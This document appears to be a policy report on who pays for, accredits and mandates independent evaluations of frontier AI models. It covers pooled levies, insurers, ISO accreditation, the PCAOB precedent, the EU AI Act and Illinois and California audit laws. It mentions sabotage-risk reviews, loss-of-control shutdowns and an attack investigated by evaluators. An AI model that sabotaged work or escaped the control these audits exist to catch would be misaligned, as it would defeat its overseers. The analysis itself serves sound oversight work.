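| Philanthropists | Strong, if the donors have no stake in the result | Weak, because grants end and interests change | Months | Limited by donors' interest |
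| Developers, through a pooled levy | Strong, if the levy is compulsory and the pool assigns the assessors | Strong if compulsory, otherwise weak | Slow, as it needs a law or a deal between rivals | Large, and grows with the industry |
| Government | Strong towards developers, weaker towards ministers | Depends on budgets and elections | Slow to start | Limited by public pay and recruitment |
| Insurers | Strong for losses they cover | Depends on demand for insurance | Slow, as it needs clear liability and data on losses | Large for ordinary losses, small for catastrophes |

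**The developer.** Anthropic is paying Accenture for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it also said that this is not how it should work. The company justified the payment by the urgency of the work and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

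Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic's evaluation fee would barely affect it, and it has a reputation with many other clients to protect. That makes it less vulnerable to pressure from Anthropic than a small evaluator would be. But Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools, which could be worth far more than the fee. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. An evaluation contract that barred the evaluator from other business with the developer would reduce this risk.

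A smaller reform is to pay the assessor before the result is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront. Advance payment stops a client from withholding the fee after seeing a bad draft, but the assessor still has a reason to please the client in order to win the next contract.

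**Investors.** Some evaluators raise private capital instead. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Investment helps a company grow quickly, but investors expect a return, so customers eventually have to pay. Banks and hospitals comparing products have good reason to want accurate tests. But if the customers are mostly developers, Vals AI will face the same pressure as any other evaluator paid by the companies it tests, and will also have growth targets to meet.

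**Philanthropy.** Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's supporters. Donations protect METR from developers' financial pressure and let it study questions that no developer would fund, though some donors may have interests of their own.

Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR has since raised far more than seemed likely at the time, but one evaluator's success during a year of alarming incidents doesn't show that the money will last or reach other evaluators. When assessments are free, charities cover a safety cost for companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars. Free assessments can also make it harder for commercial evaluators to find customers, because a developer has less reason to pay for something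 it can get free from the best-known evaluator.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would collect a levy, mainly from the leading developers, and choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a levy of 0.05% of what each company invests in general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be about $10–50 million per company, similar to what an average large American company pays its financial auditors. Six developers would contribute $60–300 million a year. The budget of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection institute, is within that range at $110 million. Even $60 million would pay for 60 moderate audits at $1 million each, more than today's evaluators could carry out.

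Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents computing power may have little capital spending, so it could pay much less than a rival that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. A levy on the computing power used to train and run models would be fairer. Computing power would be harder to measure, but auditors will need that information anyway to look for hidden training runs.

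The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods, and give assessors a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate.

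If contributions were voluntary, the rehiring problem could recur within the fund. No single developer could dismiss its assessor, but one that disliked the results could threaten to leave and take a sixth of the fund's income with it. All six might also prefer a fund that was lenient with everyone. A compulsory levy removes the threat of withdrawal, and a board with a majority from outside the industry reduces the risk of leniency. Developers should also have no say in which assessor they get.

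Like Anthropic, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists supports pooled funding. She wants companies and governments to contribute together, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. But they don't recommend any payment model, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work. One of the few real tests of a payment model took place in Gujarat.

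Governments can pay for assessments by funding a public institute. Britain spends £66 million a year on UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff. US CAISI has far less. A government institute doesn't need to please developers to get paid, but a minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country may not welcome a damning report. A new government can also cut the institute's budget or change its priorities. Public pay scales make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want.

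Governments can also pay others to carry out assessments, as the European Commission does with FAR.AI's consortium. A multi-year contract would protect an evaluator from sudden funding cuts. It would also make the government the client, which could create a conflict of interest if the government had bought the model being assessed.

**Insurers.** An insurer that covers the damage a model causes wants to know how likely that damage is. It will charge too little and lose money if the evaluator is too lenient, and it may lose the customer to a rival if the evaluator is too strict. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Underwriting Company, therefore think payment by insurers deserves particular attention. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer large discounts to developers that pass a credible assessment.

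An insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay for. If a policy paid out at most $1 billion and a disaster caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer would bear 1% of the cost, so it would have little reason to pay for research into whether the damage might be even greater. Insurers also set prices by looking at past losses, and there is no such record for engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require explicit coverage of AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

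Insurance would work better for frequent, limited harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, because claims would soon show which evaluators gave useful warnings. For catastrophic risks, the most promising combination is a compulsory levy that funds flat fees, random assignment of evaluators within each specialty, and re-checks of perhaps one assessment in five. Governments could pay separately for tests that need classified information, and philanthropists could pay for new methods and work on neglected risks.

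A levy like this needs a law, but developers that support pooled funding could start sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI could each put three years of fees into an account they couldn't withdraw from, and let an outside body use the money to hire their evaluators. The amounts would be small for them. Giving up the choice of evaluator would be a bigger concession. Reuters reports that developers' ability to choose who examines them is one of experts' main concerns about the current arrangements.

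## Who decides when assessment is required and who may do it?

Developers that can choose their own evaluator can usually also decline to be evaluated. At the end of 2026, American frontier developers admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Illinois has the first state law requiring them to hire an auditor, but that requirement does not begin until 2028. In the EU, developers that signed the Code of Practice have promised to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one.

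Requiring companies to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one, so lawmakers also have to decide who is qualified. Many industries handle this through accreditation.

### The chain of accreditation

Suppose a builder in Spain buys steel from Ohio, and the steel comes with a strength report from a laboratory the builder has never heard of. The builder can still rely on the report if every link in a chain holds:

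1. The laboratory follows ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.
2. An American accreditation body sends experts to watch the staff at work, read the records and confirm that the laboratory meets the standard.
3. Accreditation bodies from other countries check the American body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011.
4. Spain's accreditation body has agreed to treat the American body's decisions as equivalent to its own. This is mutual recognition, and the main agreement for laboratories dates from 2000.

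Different kinds of assessor have different standards, and AI evaluators do several kinds of work:

- **ISO/IEC 17025** covers laboratories. It is the closest fit for SecureBio's knowledge tests or UK AISI's cyber ranges.
- **ISO/IEC 17020** covers inspection bodies, which rely more on professional judgement. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report resembles an inspection.
- **ISO/IEC 17065** covers organisations that certify products, processes or services. It would apply to anyone who certified that a model met a standard.
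- **ISO/IEC 42006**, published in 2025, covers organisations that audit companies' AI management against ISO/IEC 42001.

Only ISO/IEC 42006 was written for AI, and the management audits it covers reveal less about a model's behaviour than the other kinds of assessment do.

A laboratory that wants accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 has to show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and compare itself with other laboratories where it can. It can use methods it devised itself if it validates them. In principle, SecureBio could therefore seek accreditation for its private virology questions without waiting for a standards committee to publish a test.

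The accreditation body would need someone who could judge those questions. Plenty of chemists can assess a water laboratory, but most people who understand virology tests for AI models work for SecureBio, another evaluator or a developer. There is also no agreed reference value for a model's ability. An accreditation body could usefully check SecureBio's security, records, staff qualifications and conflicts of interest, but it would struggle to tell whether the scores were right.

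Mutual recognition could save evaluators a lot of repeated work, because a regulator in Canada could accept a report by an evaluator accredited in Britain. But an agreement between accreditation bodies doesn't oblige governments to accept anything, and they may insist on their own tests where national security is at stake. Mutual recognition also exposes other countries to one country's leniency, as happened in the EU with the PIP breast implants.

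### How the United States has supervised auditors since Enron

Before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, American accounting firms largely supervised themselves. The large firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte's last review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, found its quality controls adequate.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its five members and must approve its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

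A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a listed company. The board writes auditing standards and inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors read the files from some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't repeat whole audits. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

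The Act also changed the relationship between auditor and client. The company still pays the auditor, but its independent directors now do the hiring. The auditor can't sell the client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge has to hand the audit to another partner after five years.

This system has improved supervision, but audits are still not consistently reliable. In 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had lacked sufficient evidence in 46% of the audits they examined, though this overstates the average because inspectors favor risky audits. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

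Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The nonprofit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and could change its own methods as quickly as private organisations do, but government would have the final say over its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of audit quality, which could start without a new law.

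An AI supervisor could read evaluators' files, as the PCAOB reads auditors'. It could tell from an evaluator's logs whether the evaluator had dropped inconvenient runs, hidden a conflict of interest or drawn conclusions that the results didn't support. Disputes over method would be much harder to settle, because the supervisor wouldn't have decades of agreed standards to apply. It could inspect every evaluator each year, since there are only a few dozen in the world. But it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the evaluators, so it would be even more exposed than the PCAOB to leaks like the one at KPMG.

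### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article does not require outsiders to run the tests.

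The Code of Practice goes further. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to its own staff, unless:

- the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable earlier model; or
- the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

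Soder and Oueslati (2025) made a similar proposal in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* while the Code was still a draft. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an assessor failed. They also wanted the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to run an accreditation scheme.

Both exceptions rely on the developer's judgment. To use the first, the developer has to decide that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which is the kind of claim an outside evaluator is supposed to check. The second depends on what "qualified" means. Without a definition, a developer could reject a demanding evaluator as unqualified or accept a lenient one. Signing the Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined when it opened for signature in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55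 but can do so in another way.

The AI Office is now working on the definition of a qualified independent evaluator. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, evaluators should know the field they are testing and have the skills to evaluate models. They should also be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts generally liked the proposal but had questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying how to score financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

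Scores could show a developer that one evaluator is strong in biology and another in cyber attacks. But if the AI Office combined all the criteria into a single number, an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest could still score well because its staff were highly skilled. Setting a minimum score for each criterion would be safer.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop stated that these requirements would apply to evaluators engaged by developers, but not to the independent experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the Act. That power lets the EU check a model even if the developer chose a weak evaluator.

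The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks who could grade these evaluators and how to take confidential work into account. The second question matters a great deal for METR and Apollo, because outsiders can't read much of their best work. The call also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and of rotating individual evaluators.

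### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

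Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the developer must give the auditor all the material it needs, and that the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework has to address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with these requirements. An audit could catch a company that promised to test for biological risks before every release and then skipped a test. But the developer writes the framework and can make an audit easier to pass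 by promising less, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its plan without establishing that the model was safe.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A well-funded laboratory could train a dangerous model and sell very little, so it would escape the audit.

Illinois has also tried to prevent duplicate audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency must identify any federal audit rules that are equivalent or stricter, so that compliance with them could satisfy the state's requirement. This simple form of recognition between governments has no practical effect on audits until a federal requirement exists. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so a member of the public who thinks an audit was a sham can't sue under it.

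California had considered compulsory audits twice before Illinois acted. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them from 2026, according to LegiPlex. A July 2025 version of SB 53, the state's current frontier AI law, would have required them from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) said the delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final version dropped the audit requirement.

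### California starts with the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who can audit AI. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory registry, and SB 813 creates a voluntary, more demanding status for "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes this status as a tier on top of the registry.

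From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors can conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors give the state's Government Operations Agency a description of their services, qualifications and procedures. They must keep their reports for ten years, and the agency can investigate violations and remove auditors from the registry.

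The independence rules are stricter than AEF-1 in one important way. A registered auditor may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). One of the METR evaluators who measured Anthropic's pace of progress was in talks about a job there. If this rule had applied, that person would have had to end the talks or leave the assessment, but it probably wouldn't have covered METR's work, because METR wasn't checking compliance with Californian law. SecureBio's tests of a new model may fall outside the registry for the same reason. The final law also dropped an earlier version's ban on auditors joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, so they can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

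The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that running the registry would cost $5–10 million a year under an earlier version of the scheme. If 40 auditors registered and their fees had to cover that cost, each would pay $125,000–250,000 a year. A three-person team couldn't afford this, so the state will need many more auditors, fees based on an auditor's size, or some public funding.

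SB 813 requires more of an auditor. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show technical expertise and explain which tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant manages conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

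Verification organisations can charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This prevents companies from paying a bonus for a pass, but evaluators still have an incentive to please companies that might hire them again. That incentive was the bigger problem in the examples of rating agencies and pollution auditors.

SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to undergo an audit. But an audit could help a company in court, because having had one under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. A judge would presumably also want to know what the audit found. If judges gave much weight to a developer simply having had an audit, developers would have a reason to buy the easiest one.

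According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have had a state commission write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no commission. The agency will set criteria for the organisations that assess models, but the law doesn't require it to set a level of safety that models must meet.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations on compulsory embedded evaluators, outside checks of companies' safety filings, and an emergency "kill switch".

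### What Newsom's expert group recommended

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026 and isn't binding. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

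A California proposal recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and keep assessing the models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would also give state regulators their unredacted findings, which could include evidence that developers remove from public reports. The arrangement would give evaluators a formal role between the people who write standards and the developers who have to meet them.

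The state could revoke a licence if an organisation lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests considering whether officials should assign evaluators instead of letting developers hire them. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Having the state assign evaluators would relieve some of that pressure.

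Another proposal would have California add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This is harder to defend because it would make thorough audits more expensive and raise nothing from METR's free assessments. A levy on developers' computing power wouldn't give them a reason to choose a cheaper audit.

The report also proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could ask a court to block the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Much of the evidence would probably come from evaluators, so a developer would have even more reason to pressure them, which strengthens the case for having the state assign evaluators.

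Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft of the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, which large frontier developers would hire for audits, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Neither proposal has become law.

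The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but each can decide who counts as independent and how much to show them.

| Rule or proposal | Who must undergo assessment | Who assesses | From when | Who approves the assessor |
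|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | The developer's own staff or outsiders | August 2025 | No approval required |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, with two exceptions | Independent evaluators the developer appoints | August 2025 | Nobody yet; the AI Office is developing scores |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An independent auditor the developer hires | January 2028 | The developer chooses, under conditions in the law |
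| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, for audits of compliance with state law | January 2029 | The Government Operations Agency registers them |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Verification organisations, if a company wants one | Criteria due May 2027 | The Government Operations Agency |
| Newsom's expert group | AI developers | Licensed verification organisations, perhaps assigned by the state | Needs a new law | The state of California |
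| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers | Licensed verification organisations the developer hires | Needs a new law | The federal government |
| White House Accord | Six companies that volunteered | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | September 2026 | The company |

### Does a legal duty make testing better?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies are more likely to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries more about companies that volunteer for tests to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

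Two other audit requirements support O'Shaughnessy's warning. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, but they were unreliable.

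Evidence also supports Bauer-Kahan's concern. No law gave SecureBio a remedy when it lost a day with GPT-6 Astra, or required OpenAI to provide the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised.

The two concerns apply mainly to different companies. Anthropic already gives METR far more access than any current law requires, so it could treat a legal minimum as permission to do less. At a developer that gives assessors no access, a legal minimum could only increase it. Some voluntary access would probably continue under a new law, because Anthropic has other reasons to offer it, including its reputation. But Anthropic and OpenAI made their strongest promises after a summer of alarming incidents, and their enthusiasm may fade. On balance, a legal duty is the better option, provided that it sets a minimum, not a maximum, and the developer can't choose a lenient assessor.

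Customers are unlikely to establish that minimum requirement on their own. Soder and Oueslati point out that carmakers can demand certificates from their suppliers, but a small European company that builds on an AI model usually has to accept the developer's terms.

A law that requires assessment would do better to guarantee the conditions for it, such as enough time, access to records and staff, and the right to publish, and let the assessor decide what to examine. If the law lists the questions an auditor must ask, a developer can prepare the answers and ignore everything else. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also want audits to cover incentives inside AI companies, such as whether managers reward staff for finding problems or for meeting a release date, and a checklist would be poorly suited to assessing these.

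The legal minimum also has to require no more assessment than the available qualified evaluators can carry out, to avoid a shortage like the one that followed the EU's medical device rules. Illinois's start date of 2028 leaves some time to train evaluators. California could begin earlier with the few largest developers and extend the requirement as more organisations earn licences.

### Which tests should government keep?

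Governments could do all this work themselves, but few have the staff. In their 2024 study of nine evaluation regimes, Stein and colleagues weigh how severe the risk is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. They want public bodies directly involved where all three are high.

Tests that involve weapons are the clearest case for assessment by a federal institute, as Thurnherr and colleagues also argue. An evaluator can't tell whether a model has revealed an important secret about nuclear weapons without knowing the secret, and governments won't share it with every qualified company. A federal institute is much better placed to run these tests than a Californian agency, which would normally have no access to such secrets. The institute could give the state its conclusion without sharing the evidence behind it.

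Governance and security audits are at the other end. Private firms have checked companies' passwords, building access and management procedures for decades, and public employees would have no obvious advantage over them.

The hardest case is the work METR and Apollo do inside developers. It uses sensitive records and concerns severe risks, so government should take part under Stein and colleagues' criteria. But METR has experience that most public agencies lack, and the engineers it interviews may speak more freely to a nonprofit than to an official who could fine their employer. Governments also have conflicts of interest when they buy AI for their armed forces or compete for AI investment.

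A workable compromise, modelled on the nuclear industry, would be for private evaluators to do most of the work inside developers, while a public body receives their full reports and keeps the right to send in its own people. UK AISI could take on the public role sooner than the much smaller US CAISI, but it would need new legal powers to enter a company without its consent.

Government should also choose which private assessments to repeat. An evaluator or developer that made this choice could steer re-checks away from its own weaknesses, and the KPMG case shows how valuable it can be to know in advance which work will be checked.

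A public body should also investigate serious accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's internal records only because OpenAI allowed it, and they had six days on site. A public investigator with the power to demand documents could have stayed until it had read them.
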